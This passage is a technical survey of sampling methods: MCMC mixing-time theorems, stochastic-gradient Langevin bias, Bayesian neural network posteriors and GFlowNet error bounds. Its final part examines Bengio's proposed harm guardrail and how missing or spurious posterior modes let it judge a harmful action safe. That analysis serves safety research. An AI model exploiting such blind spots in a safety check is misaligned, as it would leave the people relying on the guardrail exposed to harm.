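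One remedy is parallel tempering, which runs extra chains on tempered posteriors and swaps theories between them. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 reduces a valley of 100 nats to 10, which takes about 22,000 steps to cross. Bandeira and colleagues report numerical evidence that parallel tempering works much better than local moves on a problem known to be hard, finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. But they know of no proof that non-local methods avoid exponential time on the posteriors they study.

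### When a chain is provably fast

More data can also make a chain faster. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2007), in *On the Computational Complexity of MCMC-based Estimators in Large Samples*, study posteriors that approach a normal distribution, as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem predicts for smooth models. They prove that a random walk through d parameters then needs on the order of

d² × log(M/ε)

steps to get within total variation ε of the posterior. M measures how concentrated the starting distribution is, as the largest factor by which it exceeds the posterior probability of any set.

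The proof uses the chain's conductance, which is small if the chain can get stuck in some region. Conductance is the minimum, over all regions, of the probability of leaving the region in one step divided by the posterior mass of the region or of its complement, whichever is smaller. A nearly normal posterior has no bottlenecks, so the conductance is at least of order 1/d. This bound doesn't depend on the number of observations because the walk's steps shrink along with the posterior.

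The theorem covers only starting points in the region that holds nearly all of the posterior mass. The bound also grows quickly when the posterior is not close to normal. If the log posterior departs from a parabola by up to 5 nats, the bound grows by a factor of e^20, or about 500 million. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the weights of a singular network, because their posterior never becomes normal.

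For discrete theories, Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing among p candidate causes. They assume that the relevant causes have large enough effects, that the causes are not too strongly correlated, and that the prior excludes subsets with more than s₀ causes. The posterior probability of the true subset is then at least 1 − c/p for some constant c, and the mixing time is at most of order

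p × s₀² × (n + s₀) × log p

With 1,000 candidates, at most ten causes and 500 observations, this is about 350 million steps, ignoring constants, compared with nearly 3 × 10^23 possible subsets. Simulations with strong effects typically needed only about 3,000 steps for 1,000 candidates.

The chain converges quickly because, from every wrong subset, some single move raises the posterior probability by a factor of at least p². Adding the error from stopping early to the exact posterior's error, as in the bound on Q_T(A), shows that the stopped chain is at the true subset with high probability.

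Consistency alone does not guarantee that a chain mixes quickly. In their counterexample, there are n candidates and n observations, no candidate has any effect, and the prior allows subsets of every size. The exact posterior still concentrates on the empty subset. But the subset of all n candidates fits the observations perfectly, and removing any one candidate spoils the fit. In at least half of all datasets, a chain that starts there takes exponentially long to leave. The proof applies the inequality 1 + x ≤ e^x in the wrong direction, so the rate it gives is not always right. A corrected calculation still gives exponential time if the prior variance of the effects grows at least as fast as n³, which is the scaling in the simulations. The limit s₀ on subset size removes this trap. Starting the chain from the empty subset would also avoid it, but mixing time is defined by the worst starting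 point.

Extra data also helped in one of their simulated cases. When candidates were correlated and effects were of intermediate size, the chains often failed to converge with 500 observations but converged quickly with 1,000, even though the simulated effects were smaller in the larger dataset. More data speed up a chain if they remove the false peaks, but slow it down if they deepen the valleys around them.

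Better proposals can help too. *Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (2021) analyses a chain that evaluates the posterior at neighbouring subsets before it proposes a move. Under the same assumptions, the mixing time no longer depends on the number of candidates, and the paper proves that this gain can outweigh the extra computation in each step.

Nickl and Wang (2020), in *On polynomial-time computation of high-dimensional posterior measures by Langevin-type algorithms*, study a nonlinear model in which the unknown function is the potential in a Schrödinger equation and the data are N noisy measurements of the equation's solution. They describe the potential with D parameters, where D grows more slowly than N, and give it a Gaussian process prior. They prove that their algorithm computes the posterior mean to within ε in time polynomial in N, D and 1/ε.

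The log posterior in this model has a single peak and curves downwards in a region that holds most of the mass, but it may have any shape elsewhere. The algorithm first solves a simpler optimisation problem to find a starting point inside that region. The chain then follows a modified log posterior that curves downwards everywhere and agrees with the real one where most of the mass lies. Nickl and Wang point out that each model needs its own proof that a good enough starting point can be computed. For a deep network, gradient descent usually finds weights that fit the data, but a good fit doesn't prove that the weights lie where most of the posterior mass is.

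### Exponential time with a single peak

The starting point can matter even if there are no false peaks. Bandeira and colleagues construct regression problems in which the posterior concentrates near the truth and, outside an arbitrarily small ball around the truth, its density rises steadily along every straight line towards it. When the number of parameters D grows in proportion to the number of observations N, some chains that start further out still take at least e^(cN) steps to arrive, for some constant c > 0.

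The obstacle is that volume shrinks rapidly with radius in high dimensions. A ball of radius 1/3 has an eighth of the volume of a ball of radius 2/3 in three dimensions, but less than 10^(−30) of it in 100 dimensions. A random step from the outer region therefore almost always leads sideways or away from the truth, and the likelihood there is too flat to compensate. The region in between holds exponentially less posterior mass than the outer region, even though each of its points is more probable, so the bound on valley crossings applies.

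The result covers standard algorithms, including one that follows the gradient of the log posterior, as long as their steps are not too large. A chain with larger steps might reach the right region by chance, but most of its later proposals would land outside it. Bandeira and colleagues remark that a chain stuck in the outer region gives no better inference than a random number generator.

The regression problems are artificial, and the theorem concerns the worst starting points, so it does not prove that chains fail on neural networks. But it means that Nickl and Wang could not simply drop their assumption about the starting point when D is proportional to N, and many networks have at least as many weights as observations.

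### The bias from small batches

Each step of these algorithms uses the whole dataset, which is expensive for a large network. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics uses a random batch of b observations instead. An ordinary Langevin step moves the parameters along the gradient of the log posterior and adds noise:

θ_new = θ + η × gradient + √(2η) × standard normal noise

Here η is the step size. The stochastic version estimates the gradient by multiplying the batch's contribution by n/b, and omits the accept-or-reject step. The estimate is correct on average, but its randomness adds noise to every step. The chain therefore settles on the wrong distribution, and running it longer does not correct this unless the step size shrinks.

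We can calculate the error exactly in a simple case. Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 under a flat prior, so the exact posterior variance is 1/n. If we set η = c/n and draw the batches with replacement, the chain's variance is too large by a factor of

(2 + cn/b) / (2 − c)

For c = 0.1 and batches of 100:

| Observations | Exact posterior standard deviation | Standard deviation of the samples |
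|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.023 |

The standard deviation of the samples stops shrinking at about 0.023. Even with unlimited data and computing time, about two thirds of the samples would be more than 0.01 from the truth, so posterior consistency fails. Brosse, Durmus and Moulines (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove that this is a general problem with step sizes proportional to 1/n, which are common in practice. For large n, the algorithm behaves like stochastic gradient descent and does not sample from the posterior.

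A smaller step size reduces the bias but removes the advantage of small batches. In the example, η = 0.1 × b/n² limits the excess variance to about 5%. The chain then takes about ten passes through the data before the influence of its starting point fades. A chain that uses the full dataset at every step, with η = 0.1/n, achieves the same accuracy and also takes about ten passes.

Brosse and colleagues recommend a different correction. They compute the full gradient once, at a fixed point near the peak, and use batches only to estimate how the gradient changes from there to the current point. In the normal example, this removes the batch noise completely. It works less well far from the fixed point, so it does not suit a posterior with many distant peaks. Work on this bias continues, and *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) cites recent error bounds that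 hold uniformly over time.

### Full-batch sampling on real networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) avoided this bias by using the full dataset at every step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. This lets it move much further between samples than a random walk can.

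Their main network was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with roughly 270,000 weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran three chains on 512 Google TPU chips. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations over the whole training set, for a total of more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with a few hundred in ordinary training.

"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" checks convergence with R-hat, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. R-hat is close to 1 if the chains are sampling from the same distribution. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of predicted probabilities on test images, and for about 98% in a separate network that classified film reviews. R-hat was much larger for many individual weights, so the chains had clearly not mixed in weight space.

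Part of this discrepancy is harmless, because a chain that visits only one of a network's equivalent weight settings can still give the right predictions. But R-hat can't detect a region that all three chains missed, and agreement on test images doesn't establish agreement on unfamiliar inputs.

They then compared cheaper methods with HMC on CIFAR-10. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts.

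| Method | Same predicted class as HMC | Average total variation from HMC's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Another HMC chain | 94% | 0.07 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 92% | 0.11 |
| Deep ensemble | 92% | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89% | 0.14 |
| One ordinary network | 85% | 0.19 |

The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than mean-field inference did, even though deep ensembles are not designed to sample from a posterior. Still, every method that used less compute differed from HMC by more than the HMC chains differed from each other. A total variation of 0.11 is far too large for estimating a 1% risk, although it is small enough for choosing a class.

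HMC predicted well on ordinary test images but did worse than standard training on corrupted ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it have no effect on the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise makes that pixel bright in a test image, these random weights disturb the prediction. Standard training with a penalty on large weights pushes the weights attached to that pixel towards zero. More accurate sampling doesn't guarantee better predictions in new conditions, because the prior alone determines the exact posterior for weights that the training data don't constrain.

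### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had questioned whether the posterior itself predicts well in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is now a temperature instead of a number of steps. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T gives a "cold" posterior that is more concentrated around its peaks. With stochastic-gradient sampling, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single trained network, and temperatures well below 1 gave better results. They tested whether inaccurate sampling was the cause, found little evidence for it and suspected the prior.

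If the exact posterior predicts badly, a sampler that converges to it is of limited use. But a cold posterior understates uncertainty, just as a reduced KL weight does. At T = 0.1, a nominal 95% interval in a smooth, correctly specified model contains the true value only about 46% of the time. Cooling to this temperature also makes sampling harder, because the drops in log density between modes become ten times larger.

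Later work has proposed several explanations:

- Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, points to curated datasets. If an image enters the dataset only when several people agree on its label, that label carries the evidence of several labels, and the likelihood should count for more.
- Izmailov and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when they turned off data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image. Augmentation changes the likelihood, so the nominal posterior no longer follows from Bayes' rule.
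- In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reduced the effect in fully connected networks by using heavy-tailed priors. For ResNets, priors that matched the correlations in trained weights slightly increased it.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*. They could produce the effect with artificial curation, augmentation or a bad prior alone, and concluded that it probably has no single cause. In *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) add that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the effect only if the resulting posterior fits the data too weakly. On this evidence, the effect arises mostly because the model does not match what the modeller believes, so better sampling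 alone would not remove it.

### Newer samplers for networks, causal diagrams and programs

Full-batch HMC takes too much computation for routine use, and recent work tries to reduce it by choosing better starting points. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Robnik and colleagues, 2025) first trains several networks in the ordinary way and then starts a chain from each. The chains use a variant of Langevin dynamics that keeps the energy of the simulated motion fixed. The method was up to ten times faster than methods based on a widely used form of HMC, and its predictions were as good or better.

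Starting the chains from trained networks avoids the many steps needed to reach a high-probability region from a bad start, but the chains may still not move between regions. If they don't, the share of samples in each region reflects how often the optimiser lands there, which may be very different from the region's posterior probability. If one of two regions holds 99% of the posterior but half the chains start and stay in the other, the total variation error is 0.49.

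Causal diagrams pose a similar problem in a discrete space. There are about 4 × 10^18 diagrams of ten variables, and many imply the same distributions of data. Zhou and Chang (2023), in *Complexity Analysis of Bayesian Learning of High-Dimensional DAG Models and Their Equivalence Classes*, study a chain that moves between groups of equivalent diagrams. They prove that its mixing time is polynomial in the numbers of observations and variables, provided the true diagram is sparse and its effects are strong enough to detect. As in variable selection, the proof builds a path of improving moves from every wrong group to the right one.

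Programs are likely to be harder, because a small edit often breaks a program completely. Suppose a false program assigns probability 0.9 to each yes-or-no observation that occurs, and any single edit lowers that probability to 0.5. The valley is then 0.59 nats deep per observation, and after 50 observations a local chain needs about 6 × 10^12 steps to cross it.

The prior can also create valleys. Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If each extra bit halves the prior, a 20-bit addition lowers the probability by a factor of about a million until a second change makes the addition useful. Unlike a valley in the likelihood, this one does not get deeper with more data.

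Sequential Monte Carlo builds many candidate programs in parallel, piece by piece, and selects among them along the way as a particle filter does, rather than editing finished programs. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), Loula, LeBrun and colleagues use this method to generate Python code, database queries and other structured text, with a language model as the prior. Small models outperformed others more than eight times their size, and the gains came from approximating the posterior more closely. These tasks impose known requirements on the text, whereas a world model has to infer an unknown process from observations. The method can also discard a good program if its first lines look unpromising. A trained sampler could instead propose a whole program at once, with a Metropolis–Hastings step to correct its errors.

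## What a GFlowNet's training loss guarantees about its samples

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is a trained sampler that draws from the exact posterior if its training loss is zero everywhere. In practice, training stops at a positive loss, and most of the theory about how this affects the samples dates from 2025 and 2026.

### States, actions and policies

Suppose the theories are causal diagrams. The GFlowNet starts with no arrows, adds one arrow at a time, and can stop after any addition. Each partial diagram is a state, each addition is an action, and the sequence from the empty diagram to the finished one is a trajectory. The network takes the current state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. These probabilities are the forward policy. The forward probability of a trajectory τ, written P_F(τ), is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

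A reward function R assigns a positive number to every finished object. A GFlowNet is trained to sample each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward of all objects. For Bayesian inference, the objects are theories and we set the reward to prior × likelihood. The target is then the exact posterior and Z is the denominator of Bayes' rule, but we can compute a single theory's reward without knowing Z. Tristan Deleu and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to sample causal diagrams, blocking any arrow that would create a cycle.

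Many trajectories can lead to the same object, which makes its probability hard to compute. Ten arrows can be added in 10! (about 3.6 million) orders, and the probability of the finished diagram is the sum of the probabilities of all these orders. To avoid this sum, the method adds a backward policy, which takes an object apart one step at a time, for example by removing a random arrow. P_B(τ|x) is the probability that the backward policy, starting from x, retraces τ in reverse.

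We can now generate trajectories in two ways. We can run the forward policy, or we can draw an object with probability R(x)/Z and take it apart. If both methods give every trajectory the same probability, the forward policy must also produce the right objects. This is the trajectory balance condition:

Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ|x)

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned the condition into a loss:

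loss(τ) = (log [Ẑ × P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ|x))])²

Here Ẑ is a trainable estimate of Z. Each training step draws a trajectory, computes its loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The trajectories usually come from the current forward policy or a more random version of it.

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the GFlowNet samples exactly in proportion to the reward. To prove this, we fix an object x and add up the balance condition over all trajectories that lead to it. The backward probabilities sum to one, which leaves Ẑ × P(x) = R(x), where P(x) is the probability that the sampler produces x. Summing over all objects then gives Ẑ = Z.

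For a small example, suppose a theory lists the causes of some effect, and the only candidates are A and B. The theories are {A}, {B} and {A, B}, with rewards 1, 3 and 4, so Z = 8. The GFlowNet picks one cause, then either stops or adds the other. The backward policy removes either cause from {A, B} with probability ½. The loss is zero if the forward policy starts with A with probability 3/8, then stops with probability 1/3 after A and 3/5 after B:

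| Trajectory | Forward probability | Z × forward probability | Reward × backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stop | 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 | 1 | 1 × 1 |
| B, stop | 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8 | 3 | 3 × 1 |
| A, then B | 3/8 × 2/3 = 2/8 | 2 | 4 × ½ |
| B, then A | 5/8 × 2/5 = 2/8 | 2 | 4 × ½ |

The theory {A, B} has probability 2/8 + 2/8 = 4/8, in proportion to its reward. A different backward policy would change the forward policy but not the probability of any theory. If it removed B from {A, B} three times out of four, half of all trajectories would start with A, and the three theories would still have probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8.

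Older losses use flows, which measure how much reward passes through each state. In the example, 8 units leave the start, of which 3 pass through A and 5 through B. Flow matching requires the flow into every state to equal the flow out of it. Detailed balance requires, for every action from state s to state s′, that the flow through s times the action's forward probability equals the flow through s′ times the action's backward probability. For both losses, zero loss also implies exact sampling. Whitammer and colleagues introduced trajectory balance because information about the reward travels slowly back along a long trajectory under these local conditions. In their experiments, trajectory balance sped up training.

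### The link to variational inference

Whitammer and colleagues also prove that training on the sampler's own trajectories minimises a KL divergence. With the sampling distribution held fixed, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the forward policy is twice the gradient of KL(P||Q), where P is the forward distribution over trajectories and Q is the distribution produced by drawing objects from the target and taking them apart. A 2023 follow-up, *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, develops the connection.

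The ELBO uses the same direction of the divergence, so a GFlowNet that trains only on its own samples can also omit a small cluster of theories with almost no penalty. But trajectory balance can also train on trajectories from other sources, such as random exploration or a store of good theories found earlier. The zero-loss theorem holds for any training distribution that gives every trajectory a positive probability.

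### From the average loss to the sampling error

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound for samplers whose loss is not zero. It limits the symmetric KL error, which is KL(sampler||target) + KL(target||sampler). With the loss as defined above, the symmetric KL error is at most

c × √(coverage ratio × average loss)

The constant c is the sum, over all trajectories, of the absolute difference between their forward and backward probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. The coverage ratio measures how well the training trajectories reach the places where the sampler is wrong. To define it, we give each trajectory a weight proportional to its absolute difference, with the weights adding up to one. The ratio is the largest value, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's weight divided by its probability of appearing in training.

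For an average loss of 0.01, the bound is 0.20 nats at a coverage ratio of 1 and 200 nats at a ratio of one million. Hu and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their loss, so the same value of 0.01 gives bounds of 0.28 and 283 nats.

The proof has three steps:

- The symmetric KL error between objects is at most the one between trajectories, because trajectories also record the order of construction.
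- The error between trajectories is the sum of (forward probability − backward probability) × log(forward probability / backward probability). This logarithm equals the log ratio inside the loss plus a constant, log(Z/Ẑ). The constant cancels because both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the bound does not depend on the unknown Z.
- The remaining sum is at most c times the weighted average size of the log ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the root of the weighted average loss, and switching to the training distribution multiplies that loss by at most the coverage ratio.

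We can tighten the bound when the error is small. By Pinsker's inequality, c is at most the square root of the symmetric KL error between trajectories. Substituting this into the bound gives an error of at most the coverage ratio times the average loss. At a coverage ratio of 1, an average loss of 0.01 then guarantees an error of at most 0.01 nats instead of 0.20.

A small symmetric KL error also helps prevent the sampler from leaving out theories, which a small KL divergence of the kind used in variational inference does not. If the error is 0.01 nats, the sampler must draw a theory whose exact posterior probability is 1% with a probability between about 0.26% and 2.2%.

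The three-theory example shows why coverage matters. Suppose the forward policy starts with B only once in a million trajectories, but otherwise gets the proportions right, with Ẑ = 3. The loss is zero on both trajectories that start with A and about 205 on the two that start with B. If the GFlowNet trains on its own samples, the average loss is only 0.0002, but it almost never samples {B}, whose correct probability is 3/8. The coverage ratio is about 500,000, the bound on the symmetric KL error is 12.7 nats, and the actual error is 5.3 nats.

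In practice, the measured loss would usually be even lower than 0.0002. The theorem uses the true average over the training distribution, whereas a modeller sees the average over a finite batch. About 99.9% of batches of 1,000 trajectories would contain none that start with B, so their measured loss would be zero.

Adding exploration solves the problem here. If one training trajectory in ten used random actions, about 5% would start with B and the average loss would be about 10, so training would correct the error. Random exploration works less well in a large space. Ten variables have 90 possible arrows, and choosing ten at random produces a specific set about once in 6 trillion attempts. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) also illustrates how a GFlowNet with random exploration may keep sampling a region it already fits well and misrepresent other regions of high probability.

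A Metropolis–Hastings correction would need only the log ratio that the loss already computes. It would accept a new trajectory with probability e^(old log ratio − new log ratio), capped at one. The corrected chain converges to the exact posterior, but in the example it would take about a million proposals before one started with B.

### What gradient descent cannot remove

Hu and colleagues also study how quickly training reduces the loss. They prove that after T steps of stochastic gradient descent with a suitably decreasing step size, the expected loss is at most of order

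ε² + 1/T

where ε is a residual error that depends on the network. Their bound on the symmetric KL error is of order ε + 1/√T if the coverage ratio stays bounded, so without a residual error, halving the bound takes four times as many steps. With the tighter inequality above, it takes only twice as many.

The residual error exists because gradient descent corrects only errors that small changes in the weights can reduce. Suppose two theories have rewards 1 and 3, and the network's design forces it to give them equal probability. Only Ẑ is left to train. The average loss is smallest at Ẑ = 3.46, where the log ratios are +0.55 and −0.55. The gradient there is zero although the loss is still 0.30, so training stops making progress, and each theory keeps a probability of 50% instead of the correct 25% and 75%.

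The residual error is zero for a table with a separate parameter for every state and action. For neural networks, Hu and colleagues define the error but do not show that it is small. They assume that the loss is smooth and that any combination of weights that affects the log ratios does so by more than some minimum amount.

The result allows the training distribution to change as the network learns, if the changes are too small to cancel the progress from each gradient step. A fixed share of random exploration makes this condition easier to satisfy. If a separate procedure trains the backward policy, the policy's changes must shrink faster than the step size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners still need to verify the conditions on coverage, drift, and the effect of the weights, particularly for neural networks.

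### Local errors and graph networks

Some errors in a GFlowNet distort its samples more than others. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when extra flow δ is sent through one action of a perfectly balanced GFlowNet with total flow F and spreads to the objects reachable from there. The total variation distance between the sampled and target distributions is then at most δ/(F + δ). It is at least δ/(F + δ) times the target probability of the objects that the extra flow cannot reach.

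If the flow through an action is 10% too high, the total variation is at most 4.8% when the action should carry half of all the flow, and at most 0.01% when it should carry a thousandth. The detailed balance loss for that action is about the same in both cases, so it doesn't indicate how much the error affects the samples. Reweighting the actions in this loss made training converge faster on two of four test problems and made little difference on the other two.

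The theorem covers only one kind of disturbance to a perfect sampler, so it can't be used to calculate a sampler's error from its training loss. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues also identify a cause of residual error in networks used in practice. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. Without extra labels, such a network can't distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes, because every node has two neighbours in both. They prove that these GFlowNets can approximate any distribution over trees, which are graphs without loops, but cannot learn to sample correctly from some simple distributions over other graphs, however long they are trained.

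The proposed remedy gives the network information about the states that each action leads to, which provably increases the range of distributions it can represent. The limitation should matter less for causal diagrams, because the network can tell their variables apart by name.

### Bounds from the worst trajectory

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, avoid the coverage ratio by limiting the loss on every trajectory. If the loss never exceeds b², the total variation between the samples and the target is at most

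1 − e^(−2b)

If the trajectory balance loss is at most b² on every trajectory, the forward and backward probabilities of each trajectory differ by a factor of at most e^(2b). The total variation distance between the sampling distribution and the target is then at most 1 − e^(−2b), which is 18% for a maximum loss of 0.01. With detailed balance, the exponent is multiplied by the length of the longest trajectory, so the same maximum loss over 20 steps gives a bound of 98%.

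Nobody can check every trajectory in a large space, so Lei and colleagues also provide a statistical certificate. If we draw 1,000 trajectories from the sampler and another 1,000 by taking apart objects drawn from the target, and none has a loss above 0.01, then with 95% confidence the total variation is at most 23%. The certificate requires samples from the exact posterior, which we wanted the GFlowNet to provide. Without them, Lei and colleagues certify the sampler only on a subset of objects, such as the best ones found so far. We can infer little about the full posterior from this unless the subset holds nearly all of the probability.

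They also show that a good sampler can have a very large loss. For example, a balanced GFlowNet might sample from a million objects, all with reward 1 except one with reward 10^(−9). If we raise that reward to 1 without retraining, the total variation distance between the distribution of its samples and the new target is only about one in a million, but the loss on the trajectory to that object jumps from zero to 429. Their algorithm limits such jumps by adding the same artificial flow to both sides of the balance condition, which makes training more stable but loosens the guarantee.

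### Other losses and unseen trajectories

Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, proves convergence rates for flow matching and detailed balance, but with losses that differ from the squared log ratio used in practice. The rates also concern the size of the gradient, and the 50–50 example above has a zero gradient and the wrong probabilities. Another result of Yu's puts the number of training trajectories at the order of

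number of states × trajectory length × log(number of states / δ) / ε²

for a total variation of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For strings of ten binary digits with ε and δ both 0.05, this comes to about 87 million trajectories, ignoring constants, to learn a distribution over only 1,024 objects. A bound that grows with the number of states is no use for a space too large to list.

A GFlowNet also has to generalise, because it trains on a tiny fraction of all trajectories. In *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, Krichel and colleagues (2024) call a GFlowNet β-stable if changing every reward by less than ε changes every trajectory's probability by less than βε. According to Hu and colleagues, the stability result assumes that training has reached the global minimum of the trajectory balance loss, with a fixed uniform backward policy and the same total reward Z before and after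 the change. Under these assumptions, stability with β = 1/Z follows from the balance condition. The result describes how the exact target responds to a change in the rewards, and does not cover a network with a positive loss.

da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, come closer to the practical problem. They use PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error on unseen cases by the error on the training cases plus a penalty for how far a distribution over the weights has moved from its starting point. As Hu and colleagues describe the paper, it also bounds total variation by an average squared log ratio and a factor for mismatched coverage, so the basic idea of their own theorem is not entirely new. That log ratio uses normalised target probabilities, however, which require the unknown Z.

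| Work | Covers the squared log-ratio loss? | Covers trained neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Whitammer and colleagues | Yes, if it is zero everywhere | Only if a network reaches zero loss |
| Hu and colleagues, error bound | Yes | Yes, but the coverage ratio is unknown |
| Hu and colleagues, convergence rates | Yes | Only under unverified conditions |
| da Silva, Alves and colleagues | No, they study added flow | Yes, for the limits of graph networks |
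| Lei and colleagues | Yes | Yes, given every trajectory or exact posterior samples |
| Yu | No | Not for the networks' usual losses |
| Krichel and colleagues | Only at its global minimum | No |
| da Silva, Souza and colleagues | In part | In principle, under assumptions about sampling |

### When the data keep growing

These guarantees apply to a fixed reward function, but each new observation changes the rewards. In the earlier example of two theories that differ by 0.1 nats per observation, 100 new observations change their relative log reward by about 10 nats. If a GFlowNet was perfectly balanced before those observations, its log ratios for the two theories now differ by about 10, so the loss on at least one of them is about 25 or more.

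The modeller can either retrain the network or train it on many datasets with the data as an additional input. Retraining takes a lot of computation because each reward depends on the whole dataset. With 10,000 observations, a million training trajectories take 10 billion likelihood evaluations. *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation by training separate GFlowNets on parts of the data and combining them to sample from the product of their rewards. The combination is provably correct if each GFlowNet is exact, but otherwise their errors can add up.

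By the earlier inequality for Q(A), consistency survives if the KL error grows more slowly than n. With the bound of Hu and colleagues, it is enough that

coverage ratio × average loss

grows more slowly than n². In the two-theory example with 1,070 observations and an average loss of 0.01, a coverage ratio of up to about 30 guarantees that the false theory has a probability of at most 1%. With ten times as much data, a ratio of about 2,500 is enough.

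Accurate uncertainty requires a much stricter limit on the loss. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.05, the coverage ratio times the loss must be at most 0.01, regardless of n. The even stricter limit for one-in-a-million probabilities, which is 0.00009 nats in the two-theory example, also applies to this product.

The condition for consistency gets looser as data accumulate, but keeping the loss at 0.01 gets harder. After 10,000 observations, the log rewards of the two theories differ by about 1,000 nats. A loss of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1 nats in the log ratio, so the network has to match that difference to within about one part in 10,000.

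More data makes it easier to detect that the true theory is missing, provided that training reaches it. After 1,070 observations, a sampler that has settled on the false theory has a loss of at least about 10,000 on trajectories to the true one. Even if only one training trajectory in a million leads to the true theory, this loss adds 0.01 to the average, but a modeller would have to draw about a million trajectories to see it once.

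Retraining after every few observations on samples from the previous GFlowNet could help keep the true theory among the samples. If the previous GFlowNet was accurate, it draws the true theory with about its exact posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues' result for dependent data implies that, with 95% probability, this posterior probability never falls below 0.05 times the theory's prior probability. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the true theory would therefore appear on average at least once in about 20,000 samples at every stage. But if the true theory had a prior probability of 2^(−300), a sampler would never draw it by chance in the early stages.

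None of the works above proves consistency for a GFlowNet from start to finish. The convergence rates of Hu and colleagues contain constants that depend on the reward, and therefore on n. Nobody has worked out how fast these constants grow with n. For a fixed dataset, their result supports the claim that more compute improves accuracy, but only until the error reaches its residual level, and only if coverage is adequate.

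The argument is most nearly complete when the list of theories is finite and the GFlowNet stores a separate number for every state and action in a table. The table has no residual error, and a fixed exploration policy that gives every trajectory a positive probability keeps the coverage ratio bounded. If the other assumptions hold, enough gradient steps at each n would make the sampler consistent. But the table needs at least as many entries as there are theories, so filling it would take at least as much work as computing the sum in Bayes' rule.

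## How trained samplers miss theories, and whether anyone can tell

A GFlowNet can reach a very low training loss while leaving out a large part of the posterior, because it may never train on the theories it leaves out. Yoshua Bengio (2024), in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, considers this the most dangerous error such a sampler can make. He distinguishes three:

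- A missing mode is a theory, or a group of similar theories, that has high posterior probability but that the sampler almost never draws.
- A spurious mode is a theory that the sampler draws often although its posterior probability is low.
- An inaccurate probability is a moderate error in the weight of a theory that the sampler does draw.

Bengio's proposed guardrail would reject an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm. Inaccurate probabilities show up in the training loss, so the guardrail can allow for them with a wider safety margin. A spurious mode mostly makes the guardrail too cautious, and it tends not to last because the sampler draws the false theory, computes how badly it fits the data and learns to avoid it. A missing mode can lead to a confident prediction that a harmful action is safe, and the sampler's own draws don't reveal the problem.

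Spurious modes are more harmful than this suggests. If false theories take up 90% of the sampler's probability, the theories that deserve it share the remaining 10%, and one that correctly predicts harm can fall below the threshold at which the guardrail takes it into account.

In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a missing mode as a failure of exploration. They contrast it with a failure of exploitation, where training finds the right region but gets the details of the theory slightly wrong. They expect exploitation to be easier to handle, because standard methods can put confidence intervals around a network's outputs. They compare exploration to searching for mountains with only an altimeter, and they offer no guarantee for it.

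The same paper describes how even a perfect sampler can miss a theory. If a theory's likelihood is too hard to compute, a network has to estimate it. When a theory takes a lot of computation to apply, as quantum mechanics does for a large molecule, the network will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data. Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the system will then favor the approximations of chemistry where those work better in practice. But the sampler's target is no longer the exact posterior. In the earlier example, each observation raises the true theory's log likelihood by 0.1 nats relative to the false theory's. If the network underestimates the true theory's log likelihood by more than 0.1 nats per observation, the sampler will favor the false theory however much data arrives.

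### Zero loss with 40% of the posterior missing

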